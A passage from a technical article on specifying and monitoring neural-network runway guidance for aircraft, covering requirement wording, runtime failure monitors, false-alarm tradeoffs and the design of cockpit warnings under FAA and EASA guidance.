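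"All three" can mean that each channel differs from both of the others, in which case the requirement does not apply when two channels agree. This is sensible if the third channel has a dirty lens. But if the two that agree are wrong, they outvote the correct channel and the crew gets no alert.

The requirement also does not cover cases where all three channels agree on the same wrong answer. Unlike the level C sign reader, Paul and colleagues' system does not require its three networks to have different designs or training data. Their network also makes much larger errors at night, when all three cameras face the same dark runway. Three matching answers are therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

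A complete loss of data is easier to detect, but the wording doesn't cover it either. If the input filters in all three channels reject their images, there are no estimates that could differ. The hazard table classifies this loss as catastrophic, yet none of the published requirements requires the flight management system to announce it.

Finally, "announce" doesn't specify who or what should be told. It could mean a warning to both pilots, a line of text on a maintenance page or a message to another computer. The requirement also doesn't specify what the autopilot should do, so the autopilot might keep steering by one of the disputed positions during the ten cycles and after them.

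These gaps matter because the study's safety argument relies on the requirements for the network, and for the systems that receive its output, to cover every failure identified in the safety assessment. Even if engineers later verify that the flight management system meets its requirement, it would still miss the failures that the requirement's wording leaves out.

### A version that an engineer could test

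The following requirement is for the version with a supervising pilot. All of its numbers are illustrative.

This requirement applies while the autopilot is steering by the runway alignment system, from touchdown until the aircraft stops or leaves the runway. A failure begins when the flight management system has no valid lateral position or heading from the alignment system, or when the value it is using is wrong by more than 3 metres or 2 degrees. The aircraft shall warn both pilots no later than 2 seconds after the failure begins. The durations of intermittent failures within any 10-second period shall count together towards the 2 seconds. By the time the warning starts, the autopilot shall have stopped using the failed value. It shall hold the runway's known heading, using sensors that do not depend on the cameras, until a pilot takes over. No more than 1 in 10,000 failures shall pass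 without a warning in time. The manufacturer shall test this in a simulator that records the aircraft's true position. The tests shall include missing data, one wrong channel, and two or three channels with the same error, in all approved lighting and weather. They shall measure the time from the start of the failure to the start of the warning in the cockpit.

The system must alert the crew when its error exceeds the limit, whether or not the channels disagree. Failing to detect such an error therefore breaches the requirement. Under the original wording, the system could stay silent and still comply if all three channels were wrong together. The requirement specifies a simulator test along with the limit because the aircraft cannot measure its true error during an ordinary landing, but a simulator can.

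A design that only compares the three cameras would fail the test with three identical errors, which would reveal the problem before the aircraft entered service. The manufacturer would then have to add a check that does not depend on the same images, or show in the safety assessment that such errors are rare enough to justify a narrower requirement.

The alert is a warning because an aircraft drifting towards the edge of a runway needs an immediate response. The 2-second figure is a placeholder taken from the limit for Category III instrument landing. A manufacturer would have to replace it with one based on the aircraft's speed, the width of the runway and the time pilots need to take over.

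The requirement also needs to be paired with one that limits false warnings. Otherwise, a system could meet the time limit by warning the pilots on every landing, and they would soon learn to ignore the warnings.

Paul and colleagues suggest that automatic landing could serve as a backup when pilots are incapacitated, as they were on Helios Airways Flight 522 in 2005. An unconscious crew cannot respond to a warning, so deleting the word "pilots" from the requirement would not be enough to adapt it for use without human supervision. The 2 seconds would have to limit the time until another system is steering the aircraft, and that system would have to keep the aircraft on the runway until it stops.

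## Detecting a failed network quickly without false alarms

A requirement to warn the pilots about a 3-metre error can be met only if the aircraft can detect one. A runtime monitor cannot measure the error directly, so it has to rely on indirect signs: an unusual image, a large uncertainty estimate from the network, a conflicting reading from another sensor, or a physically impossible output.

A monitor's detection rate is the share of the network's wrong outputs that the monitor rejects, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Judging a monitor requires both rates, because one that rejects every output has a perfect detection rate but also rejects every correct output.

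### Checks on the input

The simplest monitor compares each input with fixed limits, as the flight recorder's battery monitor does with voltage and temperature. For a camera, it might check that a new image has arrived, that it is the right size and that it isn't completely black. These checks take very little computing and can finish before the network starts. They catch dead sensors and broken cables, but not a misleading image whose pixel values are all valid. They also miss a frozen camera that keeps sending its last good image, unless the monitor compares time stamps too.

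A monitor can also check whether the aircraft is flying in conditions the network was meant for. Dario and colleagues built one that accepts an image only if other sensors place the aircraft between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, within 4 degrees either side of the approach path, and within set limits of pitch, roll and heading. Engineers can verify these rules by conventional methods. However, the monitor needs a separate source of position, usually satellite navigation, and a camera system is most useful when satellite navigation has failed. The rules also cover only conditions that are measured. The network was not meant to be used in fog or rain, but the monitor did not check for them because the dataset had no weather records.

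An out-of-distribution detector compares each image with the training data, so it needs no list of permitted conditions. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint report by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, says that performance on new images can be guaranteed only if those images match the training data. Dario and colleagues' detector checks brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and edges, and rejects an image if any of the four falls in the extreme tail of the training values, for example the outer 1%. Like a range check, it can run before the network does.

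The remaining monitor checks the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, so it can't start until the network has computed them. During training, it records the ranges of those numbers for correct detections. In use, it rejects any detection whose numbers fall outside those ranges.

The table shows how each monitor performed on the synthetic test images, with the published figures converted into detection and false-alarm rates.

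| Monitor | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft position and attitude | 23% | 20% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% |
| Network's internal values | 20% | 8% |
| All three in series | 48% | 39% |

The detection rates are low, but a bigger problem is that the two columns are so close. The image-property monitor rejected wrong and correct outputs at almost the same rate, so rejecting images at random would have worked about as well. The position check looks equally poor, but the comparison is unfair because the check should reject an image from outside the approach path even if the network reads that image correctly. Only the monitor of internal values was clearly better at picking out errors, and it still missed four in five.

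Dario and colleagues then damaged the same images with fog, blur, noise and brightness changes. In the thickest fog, the image-property monitor rejected 96% of the wrong outputs but also 94% of the correct ones, so it was in effect detecting fog. The runway detector was still right on about 71% of those images. Whether these rejections count as false alarms depends on whether the system is approved for use in fog.

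A blur like frosted glass, similar to what a wet or iced lens might produce, was harder to detect. At medium severity, the runway detector failed on 39% of the images. The image-property monitor rejected only 16% of those failures, and it also rejected 22% of the images the detector had read correctly. The monitor of internal values did badly on noise instead. In the heaviest noise, the runway detector failed on 82% of the images, and the monitor caught only 6% of those failures because the noise also disturbs the values it depends on. Dario and colleagues conclude that none of their monitors leaves the system available often enough for safety-critical use.

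Researchers often describe out-of-distribution detectors by a single figure, FPR95, but they don't all define it the same way. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, sets each detector's threshold so that it catches 95% of anomalies, then reports the share of normal cases that it also rejects. A useless detector scores about 95%. Many papers on object recognition instead set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar objects, then report the share of unfamiliar ones that it also accepts.

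*RUNA* (2025), which tested a detector of unfamiliar objects on road scenes and general photographs, reports values from about 10% to 31%. At ten images a second, a score of 10% would mean about one false alarm every second under the benchmark's definition and one every two seconds under the swapped definition. Both rates would be too high for a cockpit without further filtering.

*OOD-RL-Bench* also reports how long each detector takes to react. The aircraft experiments by Dario and colleagues and by Valentin and colleagues scored single images, so they give no detection delay in seconds. A manufacturer that must meet a time limit would need to measure this delay on recorded or simulated approaches.

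### Why familiar images can still be a problem

The runway alignment network by Paul and colleagues shows why a detector of unfamiliar images cannot be the only protection. They compared versions of the network trained on simulated images from different lighting conditions. The table gives the loss, an average of squared errors in distance from the centre line and heading angle, so lower values are better.

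| Training images | Afternoon | Morning | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 69.6 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All conditions | 3.7 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained only on afternoon images had a loss of 3.3 in the afternoon and 68.9 at night. An out-of-distribution detector has a fair chance of preventing this failure because the training set contained no night images.

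Training on all conditions brought the night loss down to 15.7, which is still four to six times the daylight loss. About a quarter of the 179,327 training images showed the runway at night, so a night image is not out-of-distribution for this network, and a detector would be correct to accept it. But the pilots would then get no alert while the guidance became noticeably worse.

More night images might not help much. The network trained only on night images had a loss of 21.6 on them, which is worse than the network trained on all the images. Night images may contain too little information, because preprocessing shrinks each one to 128 grey values.

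Because the loss squares the errors, a loss of 15.7 corresponds to a typical error about twice as large as in daylight. The loss can't be converted into metres because it combines distance and angle. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how often the error exceeds a limit such as 3 metres. To set an alert threshold, developers need the distribution of position errors for each lighting condition.

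The processing also limits what the input filter can measure. One step shifts every image so that its average pixel value is 0.5. Paul and colleagues place the filter after this step, so a filter that measured average brightness would get the same reading at noon and at midnight. The filter would have to use contrast or some other pattern, or receive the original image. Paul and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for the filter, and they list how to define an abnormal input as an open question.

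A rule is the practical way to handle a known weakness. If tests show that the network is not accurate enough at night, the approved operating conditions should exclude night, and a light sensor or clock can enforce that far more reliably than a statistical detector. If the network is accurate enough at night for some uses, the system needs a measure of uncertainty that grows at night. The network by Paul and colleagues outputs only distance and angle, so it gives no such measure.

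### The network's own uncertainty and the shape of the runway

Valentin and colleagues' network outputs an uncertainty for each runway corner, as the standard deviation of its position in pixels. A monitor can reject any image for which this is too large. The check takes almost no extra computing time and can run as soon as the network finishes, which at 30 to 60 images a second means within about 17 to 33 milliseconds. It works well for images that are difficult in familiar ways, such as those with a distant or slightly blurred runway, but it misses errors for which the network reports low uncertainty. Other methods estimate uncertainty by running several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and comparing the answers, which takes more computing time for each image.

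The geometric check described earlier uses the stated uncertainties without relying on them completely. Four corners give eight pixel coordinates. An aircraft's position and attitude have six unknowns, so two coordinates' worth of information is left over for checking. The monitor divides the mismatch at each corner by the stated uncertainty and adds the squares. If the network is working normally and its uncertainties are right, the sum S follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, for which

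probability that S exceeds x = e^(−x/2)

A false-alarm rate of 1% therefore needs a threshold of 9.2. (The algorithm as Valentin and colleagues printed it compares the threshold with the chi-squared density, which is highest for good images. The accompanying text makes clear that the monitor should reject large values of S.)

For the test, they moved the far end of the runway by 184 metres in the network's output for every validation image. The resulting values of S were clearly separate from the normal ones. This is encouraging, but they tested only one large, artificial error and published no detection rate for smaller ones.

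For smaller errors, the designer must choose between missing more faults and accepting more false alarms. The standard formulae for this kind of check illustrate the tradeoff. Suppose a fault shifts the leftover measurements by five standard deviations. With the threshold at 9.2, the monitor misses it about 2% of the time. To limit false alarms to one in a million images, the designer has to raise the threshold to 27.6, and the monitor then misses the same fault 56% of the time.

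The false-alarm rate also depends on how accurately the network estimates its uncertainty. Valentin and colleagues found their network slightly overconfident and suggested increasing its standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold chosen for 1% false alarms would give about 4%.

Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, worked out which faults a check of this kind can cover. The corners that remain correct must be enough to fix the aircraft's position and attitude by themselves. With n corners and m unknowns, the number that can be wrong at once is at most

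n − m/2

With four corners and six unknowns, the check can cover one wrong corner. A network that mistakes the far end of the runway gets two corners wrong, so the method is not guaranteed to catch that kind of mistake, even though the 184-metre error stood out. If other instruments supply the aircraft's attitude, only three unknowns remain and the check can cover two wrong corners. Adding more runway features, such as the threshold markings, also helps.

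Some error can always hide below the threshold, so Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculate a protection level, which is an upper limit on the position error that holds with a specified probability even if the check has missed a fault. For each direction, they find the fault that moves the calculated position furthest while leaving the least trace in the corners:

protection level = (position error per unit of trace) × (largest trace likely to be missed) + allowance for ordinary noise

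If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system marks itself unavailable. The crew can then get an alert because the guidance might be too inaccurate, without proof that it is. This trigger is better for gradual deterioration because both parts of the sum that gives the protection level grow in proportion to the stated uncertainty. If haze doubled every standard deviation, the protection level would double too.

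The weak point is the assumed probability of a fault. Satellite operators have years of failure records, but nobody has comparable figures for how often a neural network misplaces a runway corner. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues assume that every corner is equally likely to be wrong and that the errors are independent, and they leave measuring the probability to later work. Fog, glare or a patch of fresh tarmac could easily affect several corners at once, so a manufacturer would have to justify the independence assumption before using the protection level in a safety case.

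### Comparison with another source

A second network, like the one in the level C sign reader, can reveal errors that cause no geometric contradiction, as long as it doesn't make the same errors. The comparison takes one processing cycle, plus any wait for the slower network. However, training networks on different data doesn't guarantee that they will fail differently. In Paul and colleagues' tests, networks trained separately on morning, afternoon and overcast images all became much worse at night, with losses of 103, 69 and 78. Comparing them would detect the failure only if they erred in different directions, and the average losses don't show whether they did.

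A different kind of sensor gives stronger evidence. A radio altimeter measures height without using the camera, and an inertial system, which tracks motion from accelerations and rotations, is unaffected by fog. Infrared cameras are another option. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) mentions earlier work that merged infrared and visible images so that a network could find runways at night. Merging the images may well reduce failures, but it leaves no separate infrared result to check the network against.

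Detection time depends mostly on the tolerance of the comparison. If the other sensor is accurate only to 10 metres, the monitor cannot act on a 3-metre disagreement, because it would raise false alarms constantly. An error that grows by half a metre a second would then take 20 seconds or more to detect, however fast the computer is.

### Checks against physics and recent outputs

A monitor can catch a physically impossible change in position in a single cycle. If the calculated position moves 50 metres sideways between two images taken a tenth of a second apart, the implied sideways speed is 500 metres a second, so at least one of the positions is wrong. Similar rules can limit the rate of turn or reject a runway that appears and disappears from one image to the next. These rules are ordinary software. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*,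 a NASA report (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), includes existing runtime-monitoring tools such as Copilot and R2U2 among its methods for assuring machine learning.

The simplest version of the check misses slow drift. A drift of half a metre a second shifts the camera's position estimate by only 5 centimetres between images, which is well within normal variation. A better monitor starts from a position that several sources have confirmed and uses the inertial system to predict where the aircraft should be some seconds later. By then, the drift has produced a detectable difference between the predicted position and the camera position. The inertial prediction also drifts, so the monitor has to update it regularly from sources other than the camera position it is checking.

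Comparing each output with earlier ones cannot reveal a failure that is present from the start. If the network locks on to a taxiway as soon as the system is switched on, every later output will agree with the earlier ones. The system therefore needs an independent position check before the autopilot begins to follow the network.

### How many detections should trigger an alert

A confirmation count reduces false alerts at the cost of time. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags 1% of good images and the system runs at ten cycles a second, or 36,000 cycles an hour. If a single flag triggers an alert, the crew gets about 360 false alerts an hour. If the flags are independent, requiring two in a row gives

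36,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 3.6 false alerts an hour

and requiring three gives 0.036, or about one in 28 hours. Three cycles take only 0.3 seconds, so this seems an excellent bargain.

Video frames are not independent. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart show almost the same runway in the same light, so a shadow or raindrop that causes a false flag in one will probably cause another in the next. Dario and colleagues treated even separate images of the same runway as too similar to split between training and validation.

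Suppose the monitor still flags 1% of good images, but the flags come in bursts of two seconds. It then flags 360 images an hour, in 18 bursts of 20. Each burst passes a count of three, so the crew gets 18 false alerts an hour instead of 0.036. A count of ten would not remove any of them. The designer would need a count of more than 20, which would use up all of a two-second time limit.

The count can also delay real alerts by much more than its length suggests. If a failure is present but the monitor flags it in only 80% of cycles, every missed cycle resets the count. The average number of cycles before k flags in a row, when each cycle has a probability p of a flag, is

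(1 − p^k) / ((1 − p) × p^k)

For p = 0.8 and k = 10, this comes to about 42 cycles. At this rate, the ten-cycle count in Paul and colleagues' requirement would take 4.2 seconds on average, and only 11% of failures would trigger an alert within one second. About one in twenty would take longer than 11 seconds. The average does not prove compliance, because the slow cases matter most when a requirement sets a maximum time.

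An m-of-n rule avoids the resets by triggering the alert when at least m of the last n cycles have flags, even if those cycles aren't consecutive. The table compares several rules for the same monitor, assuming cycles are independent.

| Rule | False alerts per hour | Average delay for a real failure | Real failures announced within 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | 360 | 0.1 s | almost 100% |
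| 2 in a row | 3.6 | 0.3 s | 99.8% |
| 3 in a row | 0.036 | 0.5 s | 96% |
| 10 in a row | practically none | 4.2 s | 11% |
| 5 of the last 10 | 0.0004 | 0.6 s | 99.4% |

Alerting when five of the last ten answers are flagged is the best compromise here. This rule produces about a hundredth as many false alerts as requiring three flags in a row, and it alerts pilots to more of the real failures within a second. It can also detect a network that alternates between right and wrong answers, which might never produce ten flags in a row. But a two-second burst of false flags triggers an alert as easily as a real failure does.

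Counting consecutive rejections before alerting the pilot helps only if the monitor separates right outputs from wrong ones reasonably well. With all three running, Dario and colleagues' monitors rejected 48% of wrong outputs and 39% of correct ones. Even if frames were independent, requiring three rejections in a row would give a false alert after less than three seconds of normal operation, on average. Requiring ten would extend that to about half an hour, but the alert for a real failure would then take about five minutes. These times are only rough, since many of the test images came from outside the intended approach path.

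Real failures are also rare, so most alerts are false even with a good monitor. Suppose the network fails once in 100,000 hours of use. The five-in-ten rule would then produce about 40 false alerts for each real one, and the three-in-a-row rule would produce 3,600. Pilots who get that many false alerts are likely to respond more slowly to a real one.

A designer can use different rules for different monitors. A missing output is unambiguous, so two or three cycles are enough to confirm it. A very large geometric contradiction might justify an alert almost as quickly, while an unusual brightness reading on its own might need several seconds or support from another monitor. The window should be specified in seconds, because a window counted in images would get shorter with a faster camera, and more of those images would be nearly identical.

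To choose the window, the manufacturer needs continuous recordings of approaches in all the approved conditions, including many in which nothing went wrong. These show how long false flags usually last. The window has to be longer than nearly all of them but short enough to leave the pilot time to act. If no window meets both requirements, the manufacturer needs a better monitor, or a fallback that can take over automatically at the first flag so the alert can wait until the failure is confirmed.

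## Designing the alert

After a monitor confirms a failure, the pilots need an alert that they can understand and act on. The designer has to choose the alert's urgency and wording, what the displays and the autopilot should do with the failed output, and whether to show how certain the detection is. Even if the alert starts within the time limit, a pilot can lose several seconds working out what an unclear message means.

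### How urgent the alert should be

The FAA's rule on alerts, 14 CFR 25.1322, sorts them by how soon the crew must know about a condition and how soon they must respond. The FAA wrote it to replace a 1977 rule that prescribed separate coloured lights, because newer systems that combine sight, sound, touch and text are better at alerting crews and helping them decide what to do. The FAA's advisory circular *Flightcrew Alerting* (AC 25.1322-1, 2010) describes one acceptable way to comply.

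| Level | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Colour | Senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | At least two |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow | At least two |
| Advisory | Less urgently | Possibly later | Any except red or green | Usually one |

Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses because a pilot may be looking out of the window or listening to the radio. A typical warning combines a red light in front of each pilot, a sound, and a message that identifies the problem. Vibration can replace the visual cue or the sound. An advisory is usually just text in a place the crew check from time to time, so a time limit controls when the text appears but has little effect on when anyone reads it.

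A general light and chime only prompt the pilots to look for the message. When looking for it would take too long, the FAA recommends a time-critical warning, which has its own voice message or tone and its own display directly in front of each pilot. Ground-proximity and windshear warnings work this way. The FAA recommends that the display cover at least 2 square degrees of the pilot's view, which at a viewing distance of 91 centimetres is a square just over 2 centimetres wide.

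Pilots landing in poor visibility may be looking through a head-up display, a transparent screen that shows flight data in front of the windscreen. They can easily miss a message on the instrument panel below, so time-critical warnings have to appear on both. Because most head-up displays have only one colour, the designer has to mark a warning there by its position, size, outline or flashing instead of making it red.

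The right alert level depends on what the crew must do. If the airport sign reader stops detecting "do not enter" signs, a caution is safer than an advisory, because a pilot might not read an advisory until the aircraft has passed the next sign. Loss of steering guidance just after touchdown calls for a time-critical warning.

If another system can keep the aircraft straight for long enough, the alert can be a caution rather than a warning, because the crew must still know immediately but can respond a little later. The manufacturer would have to show that this fallback works when the network has failed, including when bad weather caused the failure.

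### Competition from other alerts

The circular advises playing only one sound alert at a time and letting each finish before the next begins. However, a more urgent alert must interrupt the current one if waiting would delay the crew's response. Without this exception, a two-second voice message about something minor could use up an entire two-second limit.

Two warnings can also be triggered at once. Suppose an engine catches fire during the landing roll just as the runway guidance fails. Both alerts are red, but the aircraft could leave the runway within seconds, so the guidance alert should come first. Time-critical warnings normally outrank other warnings, and the manufacturer has to rank the time-critical ones against each other and document the reasons. If an alert has to wait for a higher-ranked one, the wait counts as part of its annunciation time, so a test of the time limit should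 include other alerts that are already sounding.

### A network used only when alerts are suppressed

Aircraft suppress many alerts during takeoff and landing because distracting the crew could be more dangerous than the fault. Engineers call this an inhibit. The FAA recommends an inhibit when an alert, or the crew's response to it, could create a hazard, or when the crew doesn't need the information at that moment. Its rule on alerts requires designs to prevent inappropriate or unnecessary ones.

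Inhibiting cautions during landing can hide the failure of a network that works only during landing. Suppose an airliner inhibits all cautions from a height of 120 metres until it has slowed to 80 knots. If the designer has classed loss of runway guidance as a caution, the alert for a failure at touchdown would not appear until the aircraft had slowed from 140 knots to 80. With braking of 2 metres per second squared, that takes 15 seconds and covers the most dangerous part of the landing roll.

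Exempting every network alert from the inhibit would bring back the distractions that the inhibit was meant to prevent. The designer has to decide for each failure whether the crew would be safer knowing at once. The crew should know at once about a loss of all steering guidance, because a pilot can take over. An alert for the loss of one camera out of three can probably wait until the aircraft has left the runway, provided the other two still give reliable guidance. The circular similarly distinguishes the failure of one sensor among several, which may need no alert, from the failure of the only sensor, which should produce one.

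The circular also allows an alert to move to a higher level in some phases of flight. Loss of runway guidance could be a caution while the crew prepare the approach and a time-critical warning after touchdown. The system should detect as many failures as possible in the earlier phase by checking its cameras, processors and position estimates before the autopilot starts to use them, so that the crew can learn of a problem while they still have time to choose another kind of landing.

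The requirement must also specify that the time limit keeps running while an alert is inhibited. Otherwise a manufacturer could stop timing at touchdown, resume at 80 knots and claim to have met a two-second limit. The FAA expects analysis and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety, and these should cover alerts inhibited between touchdown and 80 knots.

An inhibit prevents an alert from starting, while silencing stops one that has already started. The rule lets pilots acknowledge and silence each warning or caution unless it must be continuous. It also requires a way to silence alerts caused by a fault in the alerting system, designed so that pilots do not use it out of habit. This second provision does not cover nuisance alerts from an oversensitive monitor that is working as designed, so the designer has to make the monitor produce fewer of them.

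### What the message should say

The rule requires an alert to give the crew what they need to identify the condition and determine the right action. The message "AI FAIL" does neither, because an aircraft may have several neural networks, and a pilot would have to remember which one does what and whether the autopilot was using it. For the same failure, "RUNWAY GUIDANCE LOST, STEER MANUALLY" gives both the condition and the action.

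An "AI FAIL" message may be wrong, because a camera or cable could have caused the loss of function. A message that names the lost function is correct whatever the cause, and it matches the way the hazard assessment lists failures.

One good reason to identify the shared component is to avoid several messages about a single fault. If the same cameras support runway guidance, sign reading and traffic detection, one fault could produce three messages. The circular recommends replacing alerts that have a common cause with an umbrella message, such as one "engine shutdown" message instead of separate messages about the generator and hydraulic pump. "CAMERA SYSTEM LOST" would be useful in cruise because it warns the crew that several functions have been lost. During the landing roll, the pilot still needs the steering message first.

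The longer message is also imperfect, because "runway guidance" could make the crew of an aircraft that also has ILS think they have lost both systems. The name in the alert should match the name pilots see when they select the function and differ clearly from the names of other guidance.

Word order matters because speech takes time. At three words a second, for example, "Steer manually, runway guidance lost" gives the pilot the instruction in the first 0.7 seconds. Putting "runway guidance lost" first delays the instruction by a second, during which an aircraft at 140 knots travels 72 metres.

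The FAA advises that a voice message should remain safe if the pilot misses a word, so it should not begin with "don't". If the pilot hears only part of the message, "steer manually" is still a clear instruction, but "runway guidance" could sound like a report that guidance is working. Spoken and written words should match where practical, and crews whose first language is not English must be able to understand them.

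An instruction such as "steer manually" is riskier than a description if the alert is false, because the pilot may take over from a system that was steering correctly. The pilot also needs to see well enough to follow the instruction. In very thick fog that may be impossible, and the aircraft needs an automatic fallback instead.

### What happens to the failed output

The displays can remove a failed position, mark it as failed or freeze it at its last good value. Removal prevents the pilot from following the failed position, but the pilot can overlook its absence. A failure flag is harder to miss because it appears where the value used to be. Under the circular, such flags are part of the alerting system and use the same colours. A warning or caution needs a sound or vibration in addition to the flag.

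A frozen value is the most dangerous choice because it looks valid. Suppose the display freezes while it shows the aircraft on the centre line. With a heading error of one degree at 140 knots, the aircraft drifts sideways at about 1.3 metres a second, so after two seconds the display would be wrong by 2.5 metres.

Holding the last position sent to the autopilot can make it overcorrect. If that position was 2 metres left of the centre line, the autopilot would keep steering right after the aircraft had reached the centre. A short hold can still be useful when the monitor rejects a single image, especially if the inertial system updates the position during the gap. The designer should limit the hold to a fraction of a second and count it towards the alert's time limit if the failure continues.

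A network that alternates between good and bad answers could make the warning flash on and off, because the rule requires the system to remove an alert when its condition no longer exists. A pilot might take over, see the warning disappear and hand control back just before the next bad answer. The designer can avoid this by defining the condition as loss of the function for the rest of the landing. The alert then stays on until the landing is over, even if the network produces good positions from some later images.

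The crew also need to know what is steering the aircraft after the failure. If the autopilot changes from following the runway to holding a heading, the old mode name should disappear as the new one appears. Flashing the new name for about ten seconds, which is roughly how the FAA defines short-term flashing, makes the change easier to notice. But a mode name is still easy to miss, so it should never replace the warning.

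Another option is to disconnect the autopilot completely. Crews already know the disconnect alert, so they recognise it more quickly than a new message. The FAA cites it as an alert that pilots can respond to using training or basic airmanship, without a checklist. However, nothing steers the aircraft until the pilot acts. A safe heading hold, if available, gives the pilot more time but makes the situation more complicated to explain.

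### Showing how likely a failure is

The alerts described so far are binary. The system alerts the pilot only if the evidence of a failure passes a single threshold. A graded alert has two or more thresholds and shows the pilot whether the evidence is weak or strong.

Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested this idea, which they called a likelihood alarm display, in 1988. Their participants' main job was a tracking task, but they also had to watch a display of four numbers and decide whether the numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitor indicated how likely a signal was.

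The experiment showed that automated monitoring could improve performance on both tasks. Likelihood displays could also help people divide their attention and use the monitor's information in their decisions, without necessarily demanding more attention. These results support graded alerts when a person has time to check the evidence. They provide less evidence about the landing roll, where the pilot has to take over the steering within seconds.

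Later work on alarms gives a reason to expect grading to help, because people tend to respond slowly to alarms, or ignore them, when fewer than half are real. The illustrative figures below show how grading changes the share of alarms that are real, for a monitor exposed to ten real failures over a long period.

| Alert | Real failures announced | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
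| Binary, low threshold | 9 | 90 | 9% |
| Binary, high threshold | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Graded, "guidance failed" | 6 | 2 | 75% |
| Graded, "guidance suspect" | 3 | 88 | 3% |

Grading the alerts gives pilots a stronger alert they can trust, since it is right three times out of four. It does not make the monitor more accurate, because the two alerts together detect the same nine failures and produce the same 90 false alerts as the low threshold.

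Researchers have objected that likelihood displays could make pilots less responsive, and the weaker alert carries this risk. In the last row, a pilot who learns that "suspect" is nearly always false may ignore all three real failures. The crew would then be no better protected than with the high threshold, and would be interrupted 91 more times. But experiments have also shown an advantage for likelihood alarms when the automation is prone to false alarms, as these monitors are. Letting people check the raw data helps them dismiss false alarms, but it takes attention away from other work.

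The weaker alert is therefore worth having only if the crew can respond to it with little effort. On approach, they could compare the camera position with ILS, put their hands on the controls and prepare to abandon the landing. After touchdown they have no time for a two-stage alert, so the aircraft should give only the warning.

A designer also has to fit likelihood into the official alert levels, which are based on urgency and not certainty. "Guidance suspect" on approach could reasonably be a caution, because the pilots should know at once but can act a little later. The FAA recommends making a caution resemble any time-critical warning it may lead to, so that the crew recognise the connection.

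The display could also show the network's uncertainty continuously, as a protection level in metres against the largest error that the landing allows. The level would rise as haze thickened, so the crew could see the margin shrinking before the system became unavailable. This would be more useful than a figure in pixels, which would mean nothing to a pilot, or "80% confident", which would leave open what could happen to the aircraft in the other 20% of cases.

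A network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar image, so a display based only on the network's own estimate could show a comfortable margin during a dangerous failure. A pilot might then trust the guidance more than if there were no display. The display should therefore include evidence from independent sensors, and strong disagreement between those sensors and the network should override the network's confidence.

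### Explanations when there is no time

Under EASA's objectives for AI, a system may need to explain its decisions, which conventional alerts do not have to do. The explanations should be clear, valid and relevant enough for the user to judge whether a decision is appropriate. They might include the system's goal, the data it used and the weight it gave to each factor. The objectives are guidance, and AVweb reports that EASA has yet to respond to comments on its formal proposal.

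None of that would fit into two seconds. EASA accepts that a long explanation loses its value if the user cannot absorb it, and asks for concise ones in time-critical situations. It also goes further, seeing no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation in such a situation. The explanation can come afterwards, automatically or when the user asks for it.

The runway system's warning should therefore say only which function was lost and what the crew should do. Once the aircraft has stopped, the crew could call up a short explanation, such as "cameras disagreed about runway position". Mechanics would get the full record. EASA also wants the system to record enough data to reconstruct its inputs, outputs and interactions with the crew. An investigator could then compare when the failure and the alert began.

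EASA recommends telling the crew before an AI system does something that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, partly to avoid startling them. After a guidance failure, however, the autopilot should stop using the false position immediately, rather than keep steering by it while the crew read the message. EASA's objectives allow this, since the timing can depend on urgency.

Pilots need to be trained to respond to an alert such as "guidance suspect" before they see it on an approach. EASA asks for procedures that cover what the monitors may report about operating conditions and confidence in the output.

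### One alert in full

The following specification completes the requirement proposed earlier for the runway alignment system with a supervising pilot. Its numbers and mode names are illustrative.

| Element | Specification |
|---|---|
| When it applies | The autopilot is steering by the system, between touchdown and the aircraft stopping or leaving the runway |
| Trigger | No valid position or heading, or an error above 3 metres or 2 degrees |
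| Level | Time-critical warning |
| Timing | Text and voice start together for both pilots, within 2 seconds of the start of the failure |
| Text | "STEER MANUALLY" in red, with "RUNWAY GUIDANCE LOST" below it, on both main flight displays; the same words in a flashing box on any single-colour head-up display |
| Voice | "Steer manually, runway guidance lost", repeated until a pilot is steering |
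| Failed output | The autopilot stops using it before the warning starts; a failure flag replaces it on the displays |
| Autopilot mode | "RUNWAY HEADING" replaces "RUNWAY ALIGN" and flashes for 10 seconds |
| Priority | Interrupts all cautions and ordinary warnings; the manufacturer ranks it against other time-critical warnings |
| Inhibits | None for this warning; messages about individual cameras wait until the aircraft has left the runway |
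| End of the alert | The voice and "STEER MANUALLY" stop when a pilot takes over; "RUNWAY GUIDANCE LOST" stays until the aircraft stops or leaves the runway |
| Source | A computer separate from the ones running the networks, which treats missing data as a failure |
| Record | Images, outputs, monitor results, and the times of the failure, warning and takeover |

A separate computer generates the alert because the FAA wants manufacturers to look for single faults that could disable both a function and its alert. If the processor running the networks also generated the alert, one processor failure could disable both.

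The voice stops once a pilot takes over, because the instruction is no longer needed and repeating it could drown out the other pilot. The aircraft could detect the takeover from force on the rudder pedals or a press of the autopilot disconnect button. A foot resting lightly on a pedal must not count as a takeover, or the warning would stop with nobody steering.

If the same failure happens 300 metres above the ground, the warning needs different wording. "Steer manually" could encourage a pilot to continue an approach in fog without guidance, when the safer response is usually to climb away. The warning should read "GO AROUND, RUNWAY GUIDANCE LOST", unless the crew have another approved source of guidance and a procedure for switching to it at that height.

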